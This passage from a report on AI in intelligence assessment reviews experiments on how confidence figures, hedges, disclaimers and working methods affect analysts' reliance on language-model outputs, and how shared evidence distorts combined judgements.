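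Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations:

- The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment should issue guidance with standard terms for AI-related uncertainty and a threshold for telling readers that analysts used AI.
- Reports should remain clear to non-technical readers, with details of the system's performance available on request.
- The UK Intelligence Assessment Academy should find out what training analysts need.
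- Decision-makers and their staff should receive basic briefings on AI and how agencies test it.
- Experts should offer short, optional briefings just before major decisions that depend on AI.
- The government should create a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in assessment.

Most of the analysts and officials consulted thought a final report would usually need to say little more than that AI was used. They reasoned that the analyst is responsible for evaluating the system and should already have allowed for its limits. Leaving out further detail makes reports easier to read, but the reader then depends entirely on the analyst having evaluated the system and allowed for its limits.

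The study's proposal for condensing technical information carries a similar risk. Analysts would reduce measures such as error rates to two, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and then combine those into one "statistical confidence" rating. The rating would help them choose the probability word and the wording of the confidence statement. But a model with an excellent record could receive a high rating while summarising a single unreliable source. Friedman and Zeckhauser's results suggest that officials could handle two separate sentences, one on how well the system performs and one on the evidence for the judgement.

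The proposed briefings for officials are meant to "build their trust" in assessments that draw on AI. That is the right aim only for systems that deserve more trust than officials give them. A briefing before a major decision could be more useful if it covered the figures in the report. In the port example, an expert could explain in a minute that 85% was the chance that the tool had read a statement correctly.

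## What happens when the machine shows its uncertainty

A language model can express uncertainty as a percentage, a phrase such as "I'm not sure", or coloured shading on uncertain words. In most experiments, such displays changed how much people trusted the model or how often they followed its answers, but they improved people's decisions less often. Hedges helped most when they appeared beside wrong answers.

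Researchers measure four outcomes: how much people say they trust the machine, how often they adopt its answers, whether they follow right advice more often than wrong advice, and how accurate their final answers are. Showing uncertainty can change one of these without changing the others. An analyst who loses trust in a model may keep following it if they have no better source. If the model is usually right, an analyst who starts rejecting its answers at random will mostly reject right ones.

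Almost all the evidence comes from members of the public recruited online. The West Point experiment is the closest test with trained participants. Kahn and colleagues call advice from an extensively tested adviser "high confidence", but cadets could not tell from that label which recommendations to doubt.

### Why a hedge has to follow accuracy

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 70 of them right, and a reader with no other information accepts 80% of the 100. If the model hedges an answer, the reader's acceptance rate falls to 50%. If it hedges only some answers, the reader learns that the unhedged ones are more likely to be right and accepts 90% of them. In the last row of the table, the model hedges 24 of its 30 wrong answers and 7 of its 70 right ones.

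| Hedges | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| On every answer | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Mostly on wrong answers | 10 | 17 | 27 |

Hedging every answer removes 9 errors of over-reliance and adds 21 of under-reliance. An agency might accept this if acting on a false claim did more than 2.3 times as much harm as ignoring a true one. Hedging more on answers that are less likely to be correct reduces both kinds of error, because it gives the reader a reason to trust some answers more than others.

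The effect of hedging every answer depends on how often the model is right. In this example, when acceptance falls by 10 percentage points, people reject 7 more right answers and accept 3 fewer wrong ones. If the model were right half the time, the two changes would cancel out, and if it were mostly wrong, hedging every answer would reduce errors. Several of the experiments below used machines that were right half the time or less, so general caution looks more useful in them than it would be with a model that is right 90% of the time.

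### Confidence figures

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, given facts such as age and occupation. Participants made their own prediction and then chose between it and the AI's. Half of them also saw how many times out of 10 the AI was right about similar people, and these figures were well calibrated. The AI got 75% of the cases right, and people working alone got 65%.

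People who saw the AI's confidence figures chose its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who did not see them chose it about equally often at every level of confidence. Seeing the figures therefore led people to follow the AI's advice more sensibly, but it did not significantly improve their final accuracy.

The researchers' explanation is that cases hard for the AI were also hard for people. When the AI showed low confidence, participants fell back on their own judgement, which was less accurate than the AI's at every level of confidence. When it showed high confidence, participants mostly agreed with it already, so seeing the figure could change few answers. The experiment could also have missed a modest improvement, since only 36 people saw the figures.

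An analyst may have information that the model lacks, which would make low confidence figures more useful. Zhang and colleagues tried to test this by giving some participants a fact that the AI lacked, marital status, and telling them so. This made no significant difference to how often they chose the AI's prediction or to whether the figures helped. But in separate tests, the AI's accuracy fell only from 84% to 83% without marital status, so knowing it gave participants little advantage. An analyst who has read an intercept that the model was not given could have a much larger advantage.

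A larger experiment, reported in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), found a small gain in accuracy. The researchers were from the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas at Dallas, but their 445 participants were members of the public. Participants predicted people's incomes, their credit risk, and whether students would pass a course. One group worked alone, another saw an AI's predictions, and a third saw the predictions with a display of the AI's uncertainty.

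Most of the improvement came from the predictions themselves. The uncertainty display raised accuracy slightly further, though this gain was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). It also brought people's confidence in their own answers closer to their accuracy. In a second experiment with 600 people, performance did not differ significantly between a needle on a scale and a plot of dots, or between a single figure and a range.

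These results are a best case, because Marusich and colleagues checked the uncertainty estimates against the true answers before showing them to anyone, which an agency cannot do for a question that is still open. Even then, only 7 of the 148 people who saw the estimates in the first experiment were more accurate than the AI, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw only its predictions. Participants had the same information as the AI, so most would have done better by copying its predictions.

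Explaining the uncertainty may add little. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' confidence in their own decisions averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was not. Explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither this confidence nor how much participants said they relied on the AI.

### "I'm not sure, but…"

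Microsoft's guidance for software designers recommends first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". It cites a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, who gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Everyone could search the internet, and three groups also saw an AI system's answers, half of which were right. One of these groups saw no hedges. For the other two, the system hedged a randomly chosen half of the answers, using the first person for one group and impersonal phrases such as "It's unclear, but it seems like…" for the other.

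| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to rely on the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges also reduced agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly. Neither kind changed people's views of the system's competence or honesty, although first-person hedges made them less willing to rely on it.

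The improvement is surprising, because the software placed the hedges at random and they contained no information about which answers were wrong. Participants probably improved because, unlike the reader in the invented example, they could check the answers. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. A hedge raised their accuracy from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong, and lowered it from 92% to 89% when the AI was right. A hedge can therefore help by prompting people to check other sources, if reliable ones are available.

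At those rates, random hedges would raise accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 74% of the time. That threshold is rough because it comes from an exploratory analysis. The group without AI answers was the most accurate, and its members used a search for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% in the group that saw unhedged answers. With a system that was right only half the time, the hedges mostly recovered accuracy that people had lost by seeing the AI's answers.

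Some readers doubt that a hedge reflects real uncertainty. Most participants thought the system expressed uncertainty because it had struggled with the particular question, but a few thought it was avoiding blame. Intelligence officials might suspect the same of a model that hedges often. Microsoft warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with the system's actual users.

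Steyvers and colleagues' simulation had suggested that wording would help more if it matched the model's confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared two ways of deciding where to put the hedges. It used a puzzle in which a person describes a piece, such as a pink spiral, and an AI system picks one from a set of 24 that the person cannot see. The 210 participants, all living in Britain, read recorded exchanges with GPT-4.1 in which only 36% of the AI's choices were right. For each choice, they said whether they would accept it, undo it, ask the AI to explain it or give clearer instructions.

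| What the AI's message contained | Right choices accepted | Wrong choices accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 79% | 78% |
| Precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong choices | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges where the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |

The hedges in the last two rows had the same wording, and participants thought the AI sounded about equally unsure in both, but the effects depended on where the hedges were placed. When the researchers used the correct answers to place them, acceptance of wrong choices fell by 21 points and acceptance of right ones by 5. When the model's own uncertainty determined the placement, acceptance of wrong choices fell by only 7 points and acceptance of right ones by 19. People who saw hedges placed this second way were worse at telling right choices from wrong ones than people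 who saw the description without hedges.

The hedges based on the model's uncertainty were unlikely to help, because the model's stated beliefs had a discrimination score of 0.5, the level of chance, on the choices in this study. The score was 0.65 on the full set of recorded choices. Models' internal signals usually do better than that on factual questions. Hedges based on a better signal might come closer to the third row, but no working system can count on reaching that upper limit, because the hedges in that row required knowing the answers.

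The puzzle also showed a type of error that an AI's hedges may not reflect. When the researchers filled the board with pieces resembling the right one, the AI made many more mistakes, but its stated uncertainty barely rose. It tended to choose a single look-alike with nearly as much confidence as it had in the right piece. A model identifying one of several similar ships might do the same.

Part of the improvement came from the precise description alone, without a hedge. The description cut acceptance of wrong choices from 78% to 57% and had almost no effect on acceptance of right ones. For example, a person who had asked for a pink spiral could see from the description that the AI had chosen something else.

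### Doubt marked on single steps and words

An assessment usually contains many claims, some more doubtful than others, so a single confidence figure for the whole text is little help in finding the doubtful ones. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested more detailed displays of uncertainty on 192 people in the United States who had degrees but did not work in medicine. Participants answered eight medical questions with the help of GPT-4o-mini, which was right on four.

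One group saw no measure of uncertainty, and another saw a percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a percentage on each. The last group saw words shaded red according to how low a probability the model had assigned them when generating the text.

| | No display | Whole answer | Each argument | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
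| Final answer matched the AI's | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Final answer was right | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or people's confidence in the AI's answers. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more, by about 6 points both when it was right and when it was wrong. A general hedge has the opposite effect, and shading was no better than a hedge at separating right answers from wrong ones. Shading may have increased agreement because most words in a fluent answer are highly probable, which makes the page look reassuring. A word's probability also depends on how many other wordings would fit. If "often" and "frequently" are about equally probable, the one the model uses may be shaded red even in a true sentence, while a false sentence in standard phrasing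 may have no red words.

The diagram of arguments had a different drawback. People who saw it opened the AI's links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without a display, and also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. But their accuracy did not improve, so they seem to have relied on the model's description of its uncertainty instead of checking outside sources. This would be a problem for an intelligence agency, because the diagram can show only uncertainty that the model has detected.

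The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the layout from the quality of the uncertainty estimates, because each display used a different estimation method. The model was also often overconfident when wrong. Better estimates in the same diagram might have produced better decisions.

Bo and colleagues (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, also highlighted words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability. Their 397 participants answered two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice that was equally likely to be good or bad, and answered again. The researchers counted only cases where the advice differed from the first answer, which avoids the problem with the West Point figures on rejecting correct advice. The table gives the results for the logic questions.

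| Form of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Disclaimer added | 71% | 56% |

Highlighting helped people reject wrong advice. They also seemed to follow less of the right advice, but that change was not statistically significant. This pattern resembles the invented example, where one kind of error replaced another. People who saw highlighted words also gained more confidence after making the wrong decision about the advice than after making the right one. They rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than did people who saw it without highlighting.

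These studies asked for one answer at a time, but an analyst checking a long draft has to decide which statements deserve attention. *U-Lens* (2026) describes a more realistic test, in which people could make only a limited number of checks on a long answer before passing it to someone else. The test compared a new tool with ordinary confidence cues. The participants were 18 regular users of language models, aged 18 to 26, so a trial with working analysts would still be needed.

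### General warnings

The simplest way to show uncertainty is a notice that the machine can be wrong. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, a disclaimer reminding people to verify the information made them more selective on the logic questions. They followed right advice 1.62 times as often as wrong advice with the disclaimer, and 1.17 times as often without it. Over-reliance and under-reliance both appeared to fall, although neither change was significant by itself. This is a better result than expected, because a notice that is the same beside every answer should lower reliance on right and wrong advice alike.

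This result gives only limited grounds for expecting a disclaimer to help. The disclaimer did not significantly improve final accuracy on the logic questions, and on the jars of beans it improved neither accuracy nor the balance between good and bad advice-following. The evidence that the ratio improved was only moderately strong (p = 0.04), and this was one of 36 comparisons in the study's main results.

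Participants saw the disclaimer on only four questions in about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a notice that never changes. In Skitka's simulated cockpit, where people handled many more events, the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no effect. A warning might therefore help new users but not analysts who have already seen it many times.

More detailed warnings can reduce trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One saw only the usual line that AI can make mistakes. The others read a series of cards about specific risks of language models, each with an example of a bad answer. Some groups' cards focused on health risks, and some also explained how the models work.

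Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 in the group that saw the usual line and 2.73 in the groups that read the cards. Cards about health reduced trust more than general ones, but explaining how models work made no clear difference. Zhou and colleagues had expected the cards to raise people's confidence in deciding when to use AI for health questions, but it hardly differed, at 3.97 with the usual line and 3.85 with the cards.

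Among people who scored well on questions about AI, those who read the cards felt more confident about when to use it than those who saw the usual line. Among low scorers, the cards reduced trust more sharply but did not change this confidence. A briefing on what can go wrong may therefore leave an official who knows little about AI more suspicious of it but no surer when to use it.

Participants were not asked to accept or reject particular answers, so the experiment cannot show whether their decisions improved. Feeling unsure about when to rely on a machine may be appropriate. The lower trust may be temporary, because participants rated the systems soon after reading examples of the systems' failures. Since every group saw some warning, the results do not show whether the usual warning line has any effect.

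### When the displayed confidence is wrong

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effects of miscalibrated confidence figures. Their 126 online participants looked at photographs and decided whether each showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave a first answer, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

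Most people did not notice that the AI's stated confidence failed to match its accuracy. After ten practice photographs without feedback, 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI recognised the mismatch, as did 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one. Most of the rest thought the stated confidence was about right. Ratings of trust did not differ significantly among the three groups, but people adopted 70% of the overconfident AI's suggestions, 57% of the well-calibrated AI's and 40% of the underconfident AI's.

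In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told 126 new participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. These participants also learned after each practice photograph whether they had been right, and saw the AI's overall accuracy at the end of the practice. The table compares the two experiments. The two reliance measures use different scales, so figures can be compared within a column but not between columns.

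| AI's average confidence | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Gain in accuracy from advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, not told | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 70%, not told | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80%, not told | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |
| 60%, told | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 points |
| 70%, told | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 points |
| 80%, told | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 points |

Without the extra information, the overconfident AI increased over-reliance and the underconfident one increased under-reliance. An error of 10 points in the average confidence figure, in either direction, removed about two-fifths of the benefit of the advice. Participants working alone averaged 65% on these photographs, so a gain of 12 points with the well-calibrated AI would take them to about 77%, above the AI's 70%. This suggests that people and the AI often made mistakes on different photographs, which makes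 confidence figures more useful than they were in the income task.

With the extra information, about three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI recognised the problem. Those with the overconfident AI then relied on it too little instead of too much, adopting only 46% of its suggestions although it was as accurate as before. Their own accuracy did not improve significantly.

The reaction to the underconfident AI is even harder to justify. Learning that it was right more often than its confidence figures indicated gave participants a reason to follow it more, but they trusted its predictions less than people who had not been told did, and their under-reliance did not significantly change. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge machines by social rules, seeing too much confidence as arrogance and too little as a lack of skill.

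The researchers' description of the problem may have contributed to the drop in trust. They illustrated overconfidence with an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time. That 20-point gap is twice the real one, and some participants may have corrected for the larger figure. Because the experiment combined the description with feedback, it cannot show which of them reduced trust.

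Participants had to make the correction in their heads for each photograph. An agency that has measured the same 10-point error could subtract it before displaying the figure, so that analysts would see 70% when the model produced 80%. Analysts would then not need to discount the figure themselves, and would have less reason to distrust the model's answer.

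## Why accurate confidence figures can still mislead, and which working methods help

Even after an agency has corrected a machine's confidence figures, so that 70% of the claims rated at 70% prove true, an analyst can still draw the wrong conclusion from a figure because it does not show the evidence behind it. Some working methods supply that information, and others make people examine the machine's answer more carefully. Researchers have tested several of these methods, though seldom on intelligence analysts.

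### When two figures rest on the same evidence

An analyst and a machine both start from even odds that a port will reopen by June, and both conclude that the chance is 70%. A 70% chance means odds of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33. If they used independent evidence, each body of evidence multiplies the starting odds of 1 by 2.33:

Combined odds = 1 × 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44

Combined probability = 5.44 ÷ 6.44 = about 84%

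If the analyst and the machine both relied on the same report from the port authority, the evidence counts only once and the chance that the claim is true stays at 70%. The machine's agreement suggests that the analyst read the report sensibly, but it provides no further evidence about the port. An analyst who puts the chance at 84% in such cases will expect 16 errors in every 100 claims and get 30.

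The same problem arises when the analyst and the machine disagree. The table shows how confident the analyst should be if they started from even odds, reached 70% alone and then saw the machine's figure.

| Evidence the machine used | Machine gives 70% | Machine gives 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the analyst's | 84% | 50% |
| All of the analyst's, plus more | 70% | 30% |

In the second row, the machine has already accounted for everything the analyst knows. If it weighed that evidence correctly, its figure should replace the analyst's.

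Calibration cannot show which row applies. If a machine is well calibrated, 70% of the claims it rates at 70% are true, whether or not the analyst has read the same sources. The analyst also needs to know which sources the machine used and whether any of them share an origin with the analyst's own material. With language models the overlap is often complete, because analysts upload their own files and ask for an assessment.

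### When calibration is not enough

Most people would accept a claim more readily if either their own confidence or the machine's were higher. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) treat this as a mark of rational behaviour. They prove that there are infinitely many situations in which no decision rule that follows this pattern leads to the best decisions, even though the machine is perfectly calibrated and the person is right more often when more confident.

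An invented example shows how this could happen in intelligence work. An analyst and a machine assess 400 claims about an adversary that plants false stories. Each cell of the table covers 100 claims and gives the number that are true.

| | Machine gives 40% | Machine gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst doubtful | 10 | 75 |
| Analyst confident | 70 | 45 |

The machine is perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 200 claims in the first column and 120 of the 200 in the second are true. The analyst's confidence is also informative, since 115 of 200 claims are true when the analyst is confident and 85 of 200 when the analyst is doubtful. But when both rate a claim as probably true, their assessments often rest on the same planted story. When only one does, that one usually has a genuine source the other lacks.

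The best policy is to accept a claim only if the analyst or the machine favours it, but not both, which gives 290 correct decisions. Few analysts would think of rejecting a claim because the machine agreed with them. The best rule a sensible analyst might adopt is to accept any claim that at least one of them favours, which gives 280. An analyst who combined the two figures as if they were independent would give the claims in the bottom right cell a 67% chance of being true, when only 45% are.

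Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a machine's figures aligned with a person's confidence if claims never become less likely to be true as the machine's or the person's confidence rises. They prove that a rational person can reach the best decisions with aligned figures, and that small violations make decisions only slightly worse. The largest violation in the example is 30 percentage points, the drop from 75% to 45% in the second column.

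One way to produce aligned figures is to calibrate the machine separately for each level of the analyst's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, a confident analyst would see 45% where the machine now displays 60%, and 70% where it now displays 40%. Analysts would therefore have to enter their own confidence before the software displayed anything.

The researchers compared this theory with 15,063 judgements that 471 Americans had made about paintings, sarcastic comments, city photographs and people's incomes. Advice improved people's judgements in all four tasks. People with advice did better than the machine alone only on the city photographs, where the figures were best aligned. But the tasks differed in many other ways, so the researchers urge caution about this result.

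### An experiment with playing cards

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, then ran an experiment with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the whole pile. They stated their confidence, saw an AI's probability that the card was red, and could change their guess.

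Three groups of about 100 people used the same perfectly calibrated AI. The researchers varied alignment by changing which cards people saw. In the least aligned group, the software tended to show too few red cards when the pile held more than the AI's figure implied, and too many when it held fewer.

The researchers counted how often people ended up choosing the colour that made up most of the pile. When people's first guess was wrong, those in the two better-aligned groups corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group. In some rounds, though, the AI misled people in the better-aligned groups who had started with the right colour.

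A fourth group saw cards selected in the same way as the least aligned group's, but the software adjusted the AI's figures to each person's stated confidence. This improved the final guesses by only about 2 points. The evidence for the improvement was strong when the first guess had been right but weak when it had been wrong.

Changing the evidence people saw helped more than changing the AI's confidence figures, though an agency could more easily copy the second remedy. Adjusting the figures reduced the largest alignment error only from 20 points to 12. The researchers expect more data to help, but they had already used more than 6,000 rounds played by other participants. A card game reveals the answer at once, whereas an agency might wait years for that many outcomes.

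### Exaggerating the machine's confidence

An agency could also adjust the figures to persuade people to use good advice. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) used the same four kinds of task. The advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people, which stood in for an AI model. It was right about 80% of the time, and its confidence was roughly calibrated. Vodrahalli and colleagues built a statistical model of how people respond to advice and used it to find the displayed confidence that would most improve people's final answers. That confidence was higher than the advice's accuracy justified.

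In a test with 50 British participants per task, the exaggerated figures raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 points on cities. The improvement was statistically significant when the researchers combined the British and American results.

Exaggeration probably worked because people had been giving too little weight to advice that was much better than their own judgement. On paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time, while people working alone were right 64% of the time. The overconfident AI that Li and colleagues tested reduced the benefit of advice. But that AI was only slightly more accurate than people working alone, so people had less to gain from deferring to it.

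Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use. They did not test experts or study how people adapt to exaggerated figures over time.

Exaggeration would also mislead others who later rely on the record. Suppose a machine gives 70% and the software displays 85% to overcome an analyst's caution. The analyst writes "very likely" instead of "likely", and an official who did not need persuading accepts the stronger term. If the agency stores only the displayed figures, its evaluators will later find the machine overconfident by 15 percentage points and may correct for overconfidence it never had. Storing the original figure as well would prevent that error, but the official would still be misled.

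Multicalibration avoids this dishonesty because each figure matches how often such claims are true when the analyst has that level of confidence. But the figure suits only that analyst, so a colleague with different evidence should not reuse it. Showing analysts how often the machine and their colleagues have each been right on similar questions would be a more open way to encourage justified reliance.

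### What research says about reducing automation bias

Working methods change how people use the machine's answer without changing its confidence figure. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations can make an AI system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve their decisions. Getting people to verify the system's answers looks more promising.

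Professional experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In one experiment, highly experienced radiologists read 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

Only five of the 35 experiments concerned national security. Romeo and Conti also selected studies of automation bias or over-reliance, so their review is a better guide to preventing over-reliance than under-reliance. A method that makes people reject more advice of every kind could look successful in such studies.

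### Recording one's own judgement first

An analyst can write down a probability and the main reasons for it before opening the machine's answer. They can then see whether the machine changed their judgement, and whether it supplied new evidence or only a confident conclusion. With this record, the agency can also score the analyst and the machine separately and has the information needed for multicalibration.

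The evidence is mixed on whether people should form their own view before seeing an AI's. Romeo and Conti cite an experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw the AI's suggestion first were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. But Cabitza and colleagues found that doctors' diagnoses were more accurate when they saw the AI's advice first, although wrong advice also had more influence in that order. Some of the doctors who judged first clung to their own diagnosis, and others came to trust the AI too much after it had confirmed their opinion.

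West Point cadets seldom followed wrong advice after giving their own answer first. The civilians in the comparison also answered first, so answering first cannot explain the difference between the two groups.

The method takes a few minutes for each judgement and may increase under-reliance. It is also impractical when an analyst needs the machine to search thousands of documents. In that case, the machine could find the documents, and the analyst could read the important ones and record a judgement before asking for the machine's conclusion.

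### Making people engage with the advice

Software can also delay the machine's answer or make people ask for it, in the hope that they will think about the problem first. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them by asking people to look at a picture of a meal and choose which ingredient to replace to reduce its carbohydrates. Some participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, some had to make their own choice first, and some had to wait 30 seconds.

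The researchers analysed results from 199 people. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table compares the three forcing functions, as a group, with designs that showed the suggestion immediately.

| Choice of ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
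| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to engage reduced over-reliance, but they still did much worse than people without AI on the questions the AI got wrong. Participants also had to choose a replacement for the ingredient, and when the researchers counted both choices together, the fall in over-reliance, from 30% to 26%, was not statistically significant. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so a 30-second wait may reduce over-reliance about as much as a recorded judgement.

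The forcing functions made almost no difference to accuracy overall. Since they improved accuracy on questions the AI got wrong, they probably reduced it on questions the AI got right. The averages in the table imply that this drop was from about 72% to 67%. An agency might accept that trade-off for warnings of attack but not for routine summaries.

People also found the forcing functions more complex than the immediate suggestions. Participants who trusted the AI more, or liked using it more, tended to do worse when it was wrong. An agency that chose its software based on analysts' preferences might therefore choose a version that encourages over-reliance.

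### Tracing each claim to its source

Analysts who open the source behind a claim can catch an invented reference or a misread document. They can also find out whether they and the machine relied on the same evidence. Such a check stopped the planned boarding of the Chinese ship.

In a study of software for selecting job applicants, Kupfer and colleagues found that more thorough checking of an AI's recommendations was associated with more accurate decisions. According to Romeo and Conti, telling people about the errors the AI might make increased their checking, but emphasising their responsibility for the decision did not. Agencies may therefore not be able to get analysts to check carefully simply by declaring them accountable for whatever they sign. Dashboards that heavily condensed the information led people to check less, though their decisions were no worse.

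Tracing takes time, and it covers only the claims in the draft. Another study in the review found that people had more trouble noticing an AI's missed targets than its false alarms. An analyst also has to search for what the draft leaves out, for instance by opening a few relevant documents that the machine did not cite.

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes that the tracing accompany the report. Finished reports omit the alternative explanations that analysts considered and the biases they weighed in their sources. The essay argues that AI tools make it practical to record these steps in a searchable log that others can audit. Auditors could use the log to answer the question about shared evidence, provided it records what people and machines actually did rather than an account a model wrote afterwards.

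### Asking a second model

A second language model can reveal errors by disagreeing with the first, but its agreement is weaker evidence if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model is wrong on 10 of 100 yes-or-no claims. If their errors are independent, they will on average agree on 82 claims and be wrong together on one, so about 1.2% of the claims they agree on will be false. If half of each model's errors come from a shared cause, such as the same planted story, they will agree on about 90 claims and be wrong together on about five, so about 5.8% of the claims they agree on will be false.

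Two models from different companies may share much of their training text, and both will work from the same case file. An analyst can remove one source of overlap by giving the second model the original documents and a neutral question instead of the first model's draft. Otherwise, the second model may agree only because the draft is plausible.

The method takes little computing time, but someone has to resolve the disagreements, which would affect 18 claims in the independent case. None of the experiments described here tested it on intelligence analysts.

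### Scoring the machine's past judgements

An agency that records a machine's judgements and their outcomes can learn which kinds of question the machine answers well. The agency can then correct the displayed confidence figures, focus checks on subjects where the machine does poorly and decide which confident claims, if any, to accept without review.

Showing people the results may help less than using them in these ways. Romeo and Conti cite a 2025 study by Tatasciore and Loft in which feedback meant to match people's trust to a system's reliability did not reduce automation bias. Li and colleagues found that people who learned that an AI was overconfident then relied on it too little.

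The main drawback is the wait for outcomes, since an agency needs about 140 resolved claims to check even one high level of confidence. Multicalibration with four levels of machine confidence and three of analyst confidence would require at least 1,680 claims to cover all 12 combinations, more than the Canadian forecasts provided over roughly six years. An agency could start with questions that it can settle in a day, such as whether a cited document supports the machine's statement. Those scores would measure only the machine's accuracy in reading documents and would leave its forecasting untested.

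### Proposals from the profession

Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University argues that, before any draft exists, a language model shapes how an analyst frames the problem and which options seem worth considering. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), published in a CIA journal, makes five proposals. The table lists them with the evidence from studies already described.

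| Proposal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Mark what the AI contributed and describe the prompts | No direct test of whether this improves decisions |
| Require dissent, devil's advocacy and structured techniques | Agencies adopted the standard techniques with little testing |
| Use several AI models alongside human judgement | No direct test with analysts |
| Train analysts in AI's limitations | Training on specific errors reduced one kind of error in Skitka's experiment, but knowledge of AI did not clearly protect the cadets |
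| Keep audit logs and review cases in which AI led to mistakes | No direct test |

Describing the prompts would let reviewers notice a loaded question. Marking the AI's contribution is harder, since an analyst may rewrite a machine's sentence until nobody can tell who wrote it. Recording where each claim came from and who checked it would be more useful. A single notice that AI helped with the report would work like a general hedge, which can make readers doubt sound claims as well as weak ones.

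Nicholas Clark, a statistician and retired army colonel who served as an intelligence officer with special operations units, would limit language models to narrow uses. In *The Dangers of Overreliance on Generative AI in the CT Fight*, Clark (2025) describes a Google AI tool that was asked about the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy cat". The tool said it contains every letter of the alphabet, which is true of the familiar version ending in "dog" but not of this one. A model might similarly overlook the one detail that distinguishes a new report from many earlier ones.

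The best models can state fairly well-calibrated percentages on questions with known answers, so Clark's further objection that these models do not quantify their uncertainty is too strong. But ordinary answers still come without a percentage, and a percentage does not show whether separate assessments rely on the same evidence.

Clark mainly proposes teaching analysts, planners and commanders probabilistic reasoning, especially Bayesian methods, and improving the quality of the data they use. The training would address the shared-evidence problem directly, because Bayes' rule requires people to ask whether a second report contains anything new. The article does not test whether such training reduces over-reliance on machines.

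Martin describes how officials delegate work to intelligence services. An analyst who gives part of that work to a language model delegates it a second time. Officials cannot repeat the service's work, but an analyst can often read the documents the model used, so the analyst need not trust the model as much as officials must trust the service.

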